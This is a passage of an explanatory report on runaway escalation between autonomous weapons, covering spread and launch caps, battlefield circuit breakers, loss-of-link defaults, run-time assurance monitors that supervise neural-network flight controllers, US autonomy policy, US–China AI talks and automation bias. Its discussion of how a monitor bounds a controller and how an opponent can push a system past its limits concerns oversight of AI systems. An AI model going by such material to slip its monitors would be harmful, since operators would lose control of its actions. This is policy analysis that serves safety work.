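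The computer worm Stuxnet shows how easily a designer can choose the wrong limit. It came to light in 2010, and most specialists think its target was an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. According to *Army of None*, each copy could spread by USB drive to only three other machines, and every copy was set to erase itself on 24 June 2012. Stuxnet still infected more than 100,000 computers. A worm dies out by itself only if each copy infects fewer than one new machine on average, but a limit of three per copy permits a gain of 3, twice the gain over the strait. If every copy used its full allowance, ten generations would infect almost 90,000 machines, and an eleventh would bring the total to more than 260,000. Stuxnet also spread across local networks, which the USB limit did not cover.

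Stuxnet had another safeguard that did more to protect the owners of those computers, which was that it did nothing unless it found the type of industrial controller it targeted. The Internet Worm of 1988 had no comparable protection. It was meant only to map the internet, but nothing stopped it from copying itself repeatedly onto the same machine, and many machines became too slow to use.

Limits on each machine also add up. If 200 drones may fire two shots each and all share a fault, they can fire 400 shots. A single limit for the whole fleet would be tighter, but the drones would have to communicate to keep count, and an enemy will try to jam their signals. A commander can remove the need to communicate by dividing the total among the drones before launch, but some will then run out of shots while others have some to spare.

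### Caps on the size or rate of a response

A cap limits how strongly a system reacts, whatever it detects. In Richardson's race between two identical states, with a = 0.5, k = 0.6 and g = 1, arms grow without limit. Suppose each state now caps its reaction term at 4:

x' = min(ky, 4) − ax + g

The cap takes effect once the rival's arms pass about 6.7, because 0.6 × 6.7 is roughly 4. Then x' = 5 − 0.5x, which reaches zero at x = 10. If both sides have the cap, both settle at 10. Starting from zero, each is at 9.7 after ten units of time and at 10 after fifty. The uncapped race has reached nearly 1,500 by then.

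If only A caps, A still settles at 10. B still reacts in full, but because A has stopped growing, B's equation becomes y' = 0.6 × 10 − 0.5y + 1, which reaches zero at y = 14. One side's cap therefore bounds the spiral but leaves that side behind, by an amount that depends on how strongly the other reacts. If B reacted twice as strongly, with a coefficient of 1.2, it would settle at 26. A cannot close the gap by tightening its cap. With a cap of 2, A settles at 6 and B at 9.2, so both have fewer arms, but B's lead grows from 40 to 53 per cent.

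Unlike a proportional correction, a cap needs no current report of the excess. A's cap depends only on A's own reaction. Even if its reports about B are old or false, A's arms cannot grow faster than 5 − 0.5x, so they cannot rise past 10 as long as A's own restraint works promptly. The bound on B is less secure because it assumes that B is arming in response to A. If B wants a large arsenal for other reasons, A's restraint will not stop it.

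A cap on the launch rate turns compound growth into steady growth, though it does not end the exchange. Suppose each program may launch at most five drones in each six-second wave. One minute after the error, 66 extra drones are in the air, whereas the uncapped programs would have launched about 2,700. After five minutes there are 266, and an officer who arrives then can still intervene. If only A's program has the cap, the five-minute total is about 345, of which 141 are A's.

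### Automatic pauses

Market circuit breakers halt trading for everyone at once, and Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose a similar mechanism for the battlefield. They would build an "escalation metric" from factors such as how fast the number of combatants is growing, whether fighting is spreading to new fronts and how many kinds of weapons are in use. Arms treaties would require states to build a breaker based on this metric into their autonomous weapons and decision-support software. If fighting escalated too quickly, the breaker would pause or scale back offensive action on every side. Surveillance and reconnaissance would continue, so that commanders could see what was happening and decide what to do.

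In the earlier strait example, the metric could be the number of extra drones, with a threshold of 60. When only A stopped at that threshold, the total still reached 130. If both programs pause, the exchange ends at 76 drones, 12 seconds after the error, so B's agreement to the treaty prevents 54 launches.

A realistic metric would be harder to build. Fighting takes hours or days to spread to new fronts or involve new kinds of weapon, so neither change would register in an exchange that lasts seconds. The number of combatants could change fast enough, but A has to estimate B's numbers using sensors that B will try to deceive. Brown, Gould and Hamilton do not propose weights or thresholds, and the breaker remains an outline until someone tests versions of it in simulated crises. They suggest that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office do this.

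In cyberspace, a stop command can travel as fast as an attack. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* recounts how the FBI took down Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers. Once people had decided to act, the FBI redirected the computers to friendly servers that automatically ordered them to stop. This worked because the FBI had taken over the servers that controlled the hijacked computers. Scharre fears that automatic counterattacks, known as hacking back, could cause a flash war online, although he knew of no public example. Two states whose defences counterattack automatically would have no common server, so each would need a pause built into its own software that took effect within milliseconds, before an operator had received an alert.

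### What a weapon does when it loses contact

An operator can control a weapon only while the radio link works, so designers have to decide in advance what the weapon does if the link fails. Scharre describes a range of defaults for uncrewed vehicles. Under a fail-safe rule, a vehicle that loses contact may still attack targets that people have already authorized, as a cruise missile does, but it may defend itself only by jamming or other non-lethal means. A fail-dangerous rule also allows limited, proportional lethal force in self-defence. Under a fail-deadly rule, the vehicle may choose new targets itself.

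Fail-deadly is the worst choice for controlling escalation, because it gives a weapon the most freedom when nobody can call it back. Scharre sees little clear need for it in offensive operations, since a person in a nearby vehicle can approve targets over jam-resistant links, even though these have limited range and bandwidth. He also rejects cutting the link on purpose to keep hackers out. This might make a break-in less likely, but nobody could retake control if one happened.

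He thinks that a fail-dangerous rule might be warranted. But strictly proportional self-defence has a gain of 1. If two patrols that have lost contact match each other shot for shot, the exchange neither grows nor dies away, and a slight overestimate of the other side's fire will make it grow. Heather Roff, a researcher on the ethics of military technology, described a similar case to Scharre. She said that if autonomous patrols on both sides of the India-Pakistan border were allowed to escalate in self-defence and were linked to other systems, the situation "could escalate very quickly".

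Crews of today's automatic ship and base defences depend less on such rules because they are near the weapon, connected to it by cable, and able to disable it by hand. But a safe default can still fail when somebody overrides it. In 2003, during the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile battery shot down an allied Tornado jet, and the army then kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic engagements. Little more than a week later, a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The operator brought the system to "ready", either not knowing or forgetting that it was in automatic-fire mode, and it shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

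### Run-time assurance

In run-time assurance, a simple, trusted monitor watches a complex controller and overrides it when it is about to leave a safe range. Engineers then have to prove only that the monitor detects danger in time and that its backup action works, not that the complex controller is safe. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove properties of neural networks directly. It identifies ASTM standard F3269-21 and its predecessor as the first certification recommendations for the method.

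Military aircraft already use a monitor and a backup manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes flying into terrain as the leading cause of F-16 fatalities, and notes that pilots can black out or become disoriented in hard manoeuvres. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system compares the aircraft's path with the terrain, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. A related system prevents collisions between aircraft. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations* describes both as arguably successful partnerships between people and automation, but notes that neither uses machine learning. Their record supports using a monitor and a backup manoeuvre, but is weaker evidence of how well these would supervise a neural network.

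A monitor that interrupts too often also gets in the way of the mission, so the same work lists freedom from nuisance among its requirements. It recommends letting users adjust the settings because missions differ in how much risk they justify. Ground avoidance therefore combines a homeostatic limit, not hitting the ground, with an intervention margin that can be an adaptive boundary.

The older monitors do nothing until the last moment and then take over completely. A control barrier function allows a more gradual response. The function, h, is positive inside the safe range and zero at the edge, and the monitor limits how quickly h may fall. For example, if a quantity x has a ceiling of 10, h can be 10 − x, and the monitor can limit the rate at which x rises to 0.5(10 − x). The maximum rate is then 1 per unit of time when x is 8, 0.5 at 9, 0.05 at 9.9 and zero at 10. If the controller commands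 a rate of 3 when x is 8, the monitor cuts it to 1, but it lets a command of 0.6 through unchanged. If x always rises at the maximum rate, its distance from the ceiling halves every 1.4 units of time and it never reaches 10. If something pushes x up to 11, the formula gives −0.5, so x must fall at a rate of at least 0.5.

The factor of 0.5 determines how early the monitor begins to restrain the controller. With a factor of 2, a system at 8 could rise by 4, so the controller would have more freedom but would need to brake harder near the ceiling.

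All this assumes that the system can brake as hard as the formula requires, and a fast jet often can't. Singletary and colleagues handle this by having the computer predict what would happen if the aircraft began an escape manoeuvre now. Theirs is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. The safety margin is the smallest value of h along that predicted path. An aircraft 500 feet below its ceiling that needs 450 feet to level off, for example, has a margin of 50 feet. The system, called Guardrails, then blends the pilot's command with the escape command:

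command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × escape, with λ = e^(−βh)

If β is 1, the escape manoeuvre has a weight of 5 per cent at a margin of 3, 37 per cent at a margin of 1 and 100 per cent at the edge. The pilot notices almost nothing far from the limit and gradually loses authority as the aircraft approaches it.

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails with the US Air Force Test Pilot School on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. They completed 14 test points in five flights, and the pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to fly below a floor of 18,700 feet and above a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them.

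They report success on every test point. The system was meant to keep the load on the pilot between 0.2 and 4 g. In their model, the load provably cannot overshoot a command within those limits, but in flight it overshot by fractions of a g. The model treats the aircraft as a point mass flying without wind, and a proof about the model applies to a real aircraft only as closely as the two match. The overshoot did no harm here, but a limit with no margin for such errors would have failed.

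The VISTA can fly under AI control, but a person flew it in these tests. Two earlier studies cover neural-network control but include no flight tests. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a monitor supervises a neural-network controller in a VISTA simulation based on flight data, including a scenario with another aircraft in its path. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the safety of a planned flight in which a neural network would fly as wingman to another aircraft, with a human safety pilot on board who could take over at any time.

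### An opponent in place of the ground

The central objection is that run-time assurance has proved itself only against physical hazards such as terrain, which do not change their behaviour after an aircraft learns to avoid them. Scharre similarly observes that everyone at a nuclear power plant wants it to run safely, whereas a military system exists because of an adversary who may want it to fail. Even the wingman plan is meant to assure safety only for "reasonable" manoeuvres by the lead aircraft, whose pilot is on the same side. The VISTA pilot's attempts to break the limits do not answer the objection, because all of the pilot's commands went through the monitor, whereas an enemy's actions would not.

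An opponent makes the limit in the barrier example harder to guarantee. Suppose the system is at 8, where x may rise at a rate of at most 1, and an opponent can also push x upwards. If the opponent's push is at most 0.8, the system may add only 0.2 of its own. If the push can be as large as 3, the system must be able to pull x down at a rate of 2 to stay within the rule. If it can manage only 1, it can't guarantee that it will. A designer can measure the strongest push that gravity exerts on an aircraft but can only guess at an opponent's, and the opponent has a strong incentive to mislead the designer into guessing too low.

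One reply is to limit a quantity that the opponent cannot force past the limit. A's software can count its own launches exactly, and if it blocks the launch of a 41st drone, nothing B does can raise the number above 40. A military can build this kind of fail-safe without an arbiter, but it guarantees only A's conduct, not the outcome. A's government cares about the number of drones B has over the strait, and A's launch limit affects that number only through B's response rule. B could also use decoys to make A use up its launches.

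Brown, Gould and Hamilton address a more political form of the objection, that a circuit breaker might favour an aggressor who can achieve its aims without tripping it. They reply that designers could make the metric sensitive to subtler forms of aggression and allow defenders to respond in proportion. Defenders might still suffer short-term tactical defeats, but Brown, Gould and Hamilton consider these worth accepting to keep a skirmish from becoming a wider war.

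Their reply works best for losses a government can reverse. A side that loses a patrol or a radar during a pause can replace it, and in the capped arms race a state with 10 against its rival's 14 may still be able to defend itself. But an aggressor who needs only an hour to seize an island gains most from a breaker that stops the defender for that hour. A defender who expects this has a strong reason to switch the breaker off before the crisis.

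## The case for human decision time and agreements between rivals

A circuit breaker responds the same way to a border skirmish and the first hour of an invasion if both produce the same reading, but a person with enough time might see the difference. Many proposals therefore aim to slow the escalation loop by keeping grave decisions with people and arranging forces so that those people have time to decide. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped found nuclear deterrence theory, gave the underlying argument in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He thought the worst feature a military force could have was a premium on haste, meaning an advantage for whoever strikes first or retaliates fastest. If a country might lose its weapons by waiting, its leaders may act on a false alarm that they could otherwise have checked.

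Delay alone slows an exchange but doesn't damp it. Suppose an officer must approve every launch over the strait, and each decision takes five minutes. If the officers always approve what the programs recommend, the gain is still 1.5. The waves now double every eight and a half minutes instead of every ten seconds, but after an hour and 12 decisions the latest wave contains about 2,100 drones. However, any of the 12 decisions could have ended the exchange, because a refusal leaves the other side with nothing to answer. Five minutes is also long enough to call the other side and ask about the 16 drones.

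### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

"Human control" can mean three different arrangements, and they differ most in what happens when the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | The person's task | If the person does nothing | Over the strait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Authorize every launch or shot | The system waits | No drone leaves without an officer's order |
| Supervision with a veto | Watch the system and stop it if necessary | The system acts | Drones leave after ten seconds unless the officer objects |
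| Limits set in advance | Choose the targets, area, time and numbers beforehand | The system acts within the limits | The program launches up to 40 drones, then stops |

Military writers call approval "in the loop" and supervision "on the loop". Suppose B's officer needs 20 seconds to understand the display. If launches need the officer's approval, the officer refuses the first one and the exchange ends with A's 16 drones. If the officer instead has ten seconds to veto a launch, B's 24 drones leave before the officer understands the display. A's program launches 36 more before B's next launch is due, so even if the officer vetoes that launch in time, 76 drones are over the strait.

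However, when weapons need human approval, a large salvo may overwhelm the crew, and a drone cannot act if an enemy jams its radio link. Limits set in advance work without a link or a quick decision, but the person who sets them has to foresee the situation.

The US military expects to rely less on human approval in future. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg later reviewed. Bloomberg's report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, says the doctrine describes current practice as a person initiating actions. The doctrine also envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does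 not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine, since the official described present systems and the doctrine's chapter is about the future. But if officers moved from initiating actions to monitoring them, their silence would allow an action to proceed instead of preventing it.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on these choices is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon with suitable limits may already have exercised enough judgment.

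The clause closest to a built-in limit requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and an area that fit what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or ask the operator for further input before continuing. The 2012 version mentioned only time, and the revision added area. Suppose a drone has permission to attack radars inside a 10-kilometre square for 30 minutes. If its target drives out of the square, the drone must break off or call its operator. If an enemy is jamming the link, the drone can only break off.

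A separate rule applies to semi-autonomous weapons, which may attack only targets that a person has selected. Designers must ensure that these weapons do not choose new targets after losing contact, which rules out a fail-deadly default. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some supervised defences from this review, including those that protect crewed ships and bases against sudden or saturating attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

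The directive doesn't define "appropriate", the key word in its central requirement. The Arms Control Association complains that the 2023 text again omits any clarification, and Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the revision a missed opportunity to resolve the ambiguities of the 2012 version. The American government prefers the vagueness, and its officials argued in a paper for UN talks in 2018 that no fixed level of human judgment suits every weapon and every situation. CNAS (2023) points out in its annotated copy of the directive that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has been a centrepiece of the American position at the UN, so changing it would have been very significant.

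The directive's gaps in coverage matter at least as much for runaway escalation as its vagueness. The Department of Defense excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and mines from it. Bradford Tousley thought events in cyberspace could go wrong in milliseconds, so the rule on human judgment doesn't apply where people have the least time. The exclusion of unarmed platforms covers surveillance drones, although a rival's software might respond to one as it would to an armed drone. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic notes that the directive doesn't bind the CIA either.

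The directive's notion of failure is also narrow. It aims to reduce "unintended engagements", which the 2012 text, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines as force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. The causes it lists include jamming, spoofing and decoys as well as software faults. But each launch in the strait follows the rule its owner chose. If the drones later fire on the targets their operators selected, no unintended engagement has occurred, even though neither government wanted the battle.

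The directive's future became uncertain in 2026. A presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, an Argentine reprint of a Bloomberg report. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions, and observed that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

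On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department in a memorandum to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) describes the command as still a concept, which may need action from Congress to get its envisioned budget and purchasing powers. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgment as the military adopts AI. Neither had passed by late November, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

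### Nuclear launch

Policy is firmer on nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review commits the country to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Because it includes "informing", the commitment covers judging whether a warning is real as well as carrying out an order. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year.

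Congress included a statement of policy in the defence authorization act for 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human actions. A statement of policy is weaker than a prohibition because it creates no penalty and a later Congress can replace it. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu had proposed a stricter measure in 2023, a ban on federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but that Congress ended without passing it.

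Requiring "positive human actions" is the same as requiring approval of each action, because nothing launches unless someone turns the keys. This rule prevents a machine from launching missiles by itself, but it doesn't give the president more time. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine close to the coast can take less than 15. Detecting the attack, assessing it and transmitting an order use up most of that time. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide. A president who is told in those six minutes that software has classified an attack as genuine can satisfy the rule just by approving a launch.

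Schelling's argument bears more directly on those six minutes than the rule does. A country whose submarines would survive a first strike can wait to see whether warheads explode before it responds. A country that depends on missiles in known silos is under pressure to fire them before they are destroyed. The value of a human decision therefore depends on how a country arranges its forces, and the false alarms of the Cold War are frightening largely because they left so little time.

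### Hotlines and naval rules

Rivals can also agree on ways to give each other more time or information. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American government needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up a direct teletype link the next year. They first made serious use of it during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft toward it and told Moscow over the link that they were going only to investigate. The Soviet navy might have reacted to the aircraft, but the explanation reached Moscow in time to prevent a misreading.

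A hotline message helps more when an attacker would be less likely to send it, so hotlines work best for claims that the other side can check. Suppose B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A's 16 extra drones are the start of an attack, and A calls to say they are a mistake. If A would make this call after 95 per cent of real mistakes but also in half of real attacks, B's estimate should fall to about 18 per cent. If an attacker would be just as likely to call, it should stay at 30 per cent. Now suppose A also turns the drones around, which B can check. If A would do both after 95 per cent of mistakes but in only 5 per cent of attacks, the estimate should fall to about 2 per cent.

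A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing declined. Even a prompt answer comes too late when automated systems exchange fire within seconds, so a hotline is better suited to the slower crisis loop.

The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 sets rules that apply before anyone needs to call. Warships of the two navies had been shadowing each other at close range, and several had collided. The agreement requires ships to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions, and avoid manoeuvring through the other side's formations. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. The navies give several days' warning of dangerous activities on the high seas, exchange information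 about collisions through their attachés, and meet every year to go over what went wrong.

These rules reduce the number of false signals without limiting how many ships either navy may have or where on the high seas they may sail. When captains no longer aim guns as a taunt, an aimed gun is better evidence of an attack, and a captain who sees none can wait with less risk. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Better relations in the 1970s probably account for part of the decline, since the two governments signed the agreement at the same summit as their first nuclear arms limits. The agreement did not settle a dispute over passage through territorial waters, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea over it.

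Horowitz and Scharre (2021), in *AI and International Stability*, proposed an equivalent for autonomous systems. They reasoned that militaries will soon operate uncrewed ships and aircraft near each other in disputed areas, where a machine's behaviour may surprise the other side and perhaps its own operators. Their list of confidence-building measures also includes marking autonomous vehicles so that others can recognize them, keeping them out of some areas, and strict human control over nuclear launch.

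The naval model needs some changes to suit machines, because a captain can interpret "keep well clear" but a program needs a specified distance. On the other hand, a program will keep to a coded distance when an angry captain might not. Advance notice could be especially useful. Suppose A and B agree to announce overlaps between patrols, and A's notice for the evening covers up to 20 extra drones for ten minutes. B's software subtracts the announced drones from its count before it applies its three-for-two rule. The 16 drones then produce no response, so the exchange never begins.

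The same notice could hide the first 16 drones of a real attack, so B would want the permitted number to be small enough that it could withstand such a deception. An agreement on how software must behave is also harder to check than one on where a ship may aim its guns. Such rules mostly reduce the number of errors that start an exchange. They leave the gain at 1.5, so a single unannounced drone would still set off growing waves.

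### The US–China channel and the November talks

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement provided no way to check that either side was complying. Still, both governments have now publicly accepted the principle, and neither had to reveal anything about its command system.

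Talks on AI in general resumed under Donald Trump in September 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported candid exchanges alongside that month's trade talks, and on 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) set the two official texts side by side. They match closely, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. Both governments expected another exchange in or by November, a deadline that Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) also reported.

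The channel's most likely use is in cyberspace, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover. Quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure on their own, and finds it unclear how either government would persuade the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A hotline gives them a way to begin that conversation, but the investor Stephen Wu asks in the same article whether the text defines an "incident" and who staffs each end. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

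*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US–China AI dialogue will discuss in November"), by the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天, lists shared categories of risk and rules for reporting incidents as expected agenda items. The rules would cover which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what follows if it doesn't. The reporting deadline matters most for escalation. A requirement to report within 24 hours would help investigators learn from an incident, but it would not help contain a crisis that doubles every 12 hours, because the crisis would have quadrupled by the deadline.

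Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes much further than the 2024 nuclear statement. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in the written statements released after the talks. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi called on both countries to keep AI always under human control, but does not mention military operations.

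Even if both leaders meant what Bessent described, the rule would not cover most of what happens in the strait. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether approving a whole operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. If one approval covers the operation, a minister who authorized the patrols last spring would count as "involved" in everything that followed. Each wave of launches might also be too small to count as major. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

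According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round of the dialogue, and the two governments set the next round for 27 November. Whether the November round took place is unconfirmed.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A group of experts has been asked to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the treaty's review conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a result. The UN General Assembly votes by majority. In December 2024 it passed a resolution calling for further consultations, with 166 states in favour, three against, including Russia, and 15 abstaining. Such votes can show what governments think, but the assembly's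 resolutions don't bind the states that build the weapons.

Many participants favour a combination of bans and limits. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and those designed to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which forces use them. It also wanted people to be able to intervene in time and switch the weapon off.

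The Red Cross drew up these limits to protect civilians and soldiers, but several would also curb escalation. A cap on the scale of use, for example, resembles the launch budget that ended the exchange over the strait. A ban on attacking people would not curb escalation, because two drone fleets can escalate by attacking each other's machines. A treaty could therefore satisfy its main supporters and still permit a flash war between uncrewed forces.

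### Present without being in control

These rules all assume that the person in the loop can decide. The Patriot missile batteries in Iraq in 2003 had trained crews who could have stopped every launch. On 23 March, one battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both men on board. The software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the jet's identification signal was not working or did not get through. According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. They had trained to recognize generic threats and react quickly, with little practice in spotting false alarms. Their battery also lacked the communication links that might have allowed a headquarters to correct them.

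Ten days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after an operator readied the battery without realizing that this amounted to permission to fire. The crew that fired on the Tornado, by contrast, had the chance to judge but too little reason to doubt the software. On 24 March, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the plane, damaging the radar but hurting nobody.

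The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. That trust was dangerous because enemy missiles were far rarer than friendly aircraft. According to the report, Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks during the main fighting, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had detected all nine attacks and mistaken one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms and nine real ones. An operator who approved every engagement would have been wrong 82 per cent of the time, and one who refused them all would have let nine missiles through. An exercise in which every alarm represents an attack would not reveal this problem.

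Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine did not report it (an omission error), or to do what the machine recommends even though other evidence contradicts it (a commission error). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested for both errors with 80 students in a simplified flight simulator. All of them could see gauges that were always right, and half also had an automated aid that reported events and recommended actions.

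The aid failed to report six events. The students without an aid responded to 97 per cent of these events, and those with one responded to 59 per cent. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, the students using it followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time. The usually reliable aid therefore made students worse at handling the cases in which a supervisor is supposed to help.

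Experts make errors similar to those of students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put 25 airline pilots through simulated flights. All the pilots who received a false engine-fire warning shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Some later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared. The pilots' caution is understandable, since shutting down one engine is usually survivable and a fire may not be. A commander who thinks a late response would be fatal has the same reason to act on a warning that may be false.

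These rates suggest what an approval rule might achieve over the strait. If 12 officers in turn each independently had a 65 per cent chance of approving a mistaken launch, the chance of all 12 approving would be less than 1 per cent. But officers who look at the same faulty track will tend to make the same mistake. In the extreme case, all 12 make the same decision, and the chance that they all approve stays near 65 per cent. By the third or fourth wave there are also real drones to see, so each further launch looks more reasonable than the one before.

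Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, worries about the same pressure. He told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations in wartime unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He also noted a lack of concrete scenarios for how AI errors might start or escalate a war. Without them, it is hard to decide which decisions the rules should reserve for people.

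### Training, displays and more warning

Defenders of human control reply that the Patriot crews had bad training, confusing displays and very little time, and that a military can improve all three. The evidence partly supports them. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues told some participants about automation bias before the test. This reduced commission errors, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, but not omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Commission errors matter more here, because a mistaken launch usually begins with a false alarm.

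In the same experiment, pairs made just as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. This suggests that adding a second officer would not fix the problem, at least if both watch the same display. A second officer with a separate source of information, such as a telephone line to the other side's headquarters, might do better. In another study from 2000, Skitka and Mosier found that participants made fewer errors when they expected to account for their accuracy or their overall performance.

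Knowledge of AI may also help, though more knowledge is not always better. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make an officer more credulous. However, the participants were members of the public, and soldiers who use one system every day may learn its faults.

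In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people, because they mistook it for an attacking fighter. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but several of the crew reported that it was descending toward them. The navy's investigation recommended that the main display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so that nobody under stress had to work it out from changing numbers. A better display might have prevented the mistake, but the case is still awkward for advocates of human control, because the crew were wrong about something the computers had recorded correctly.

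The airliner was in the air for about seven minutes, which is far longer than the veto over the strait allows but was still too little time for a frightened crew who were also fighting gunboats. Extra time helps most if somebody uses it to look for evidence against the first impression. A commander could require the officer, before approving any launch, to name one observation that would count against an attack and report whether anyone had looked for it.

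Distance is the simplest way to gain time, but how much time it gains depends on the weapon. Suppose A and B keep their patrols 50 kilometres apart. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour takes 20 minutes to cross the gap, long enough for several people to confer and decide. A cruise missile at 900 kilometres an hour takes a little over three minutes, and a hypersonic missile at 6,000 takes 30 seconds. To give an officer 20 minutes against the hypersonic missile, the two sides would have to stay 2,000 kilometres apart, and no strait is that wide. In a strait, each side instead needs forces that can survive the first hit, so that an officer can still decide how to respond after the missile lands.

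## The case that limits are unnecessary or will not last

The controls described so far are worth adopting only if runaway escalation is a real prospect and governments keep the limits they adopt. Some sceptics doubt the danger because they expect armed forces to automate slowly and leaders to keep decisions on escalation for themselves. Others accept the danger but expect rivals competing for speed to remove the limits. Much of the disagreement among these sceptics is about whether the faster side wins.

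### Why armed forces may hold back

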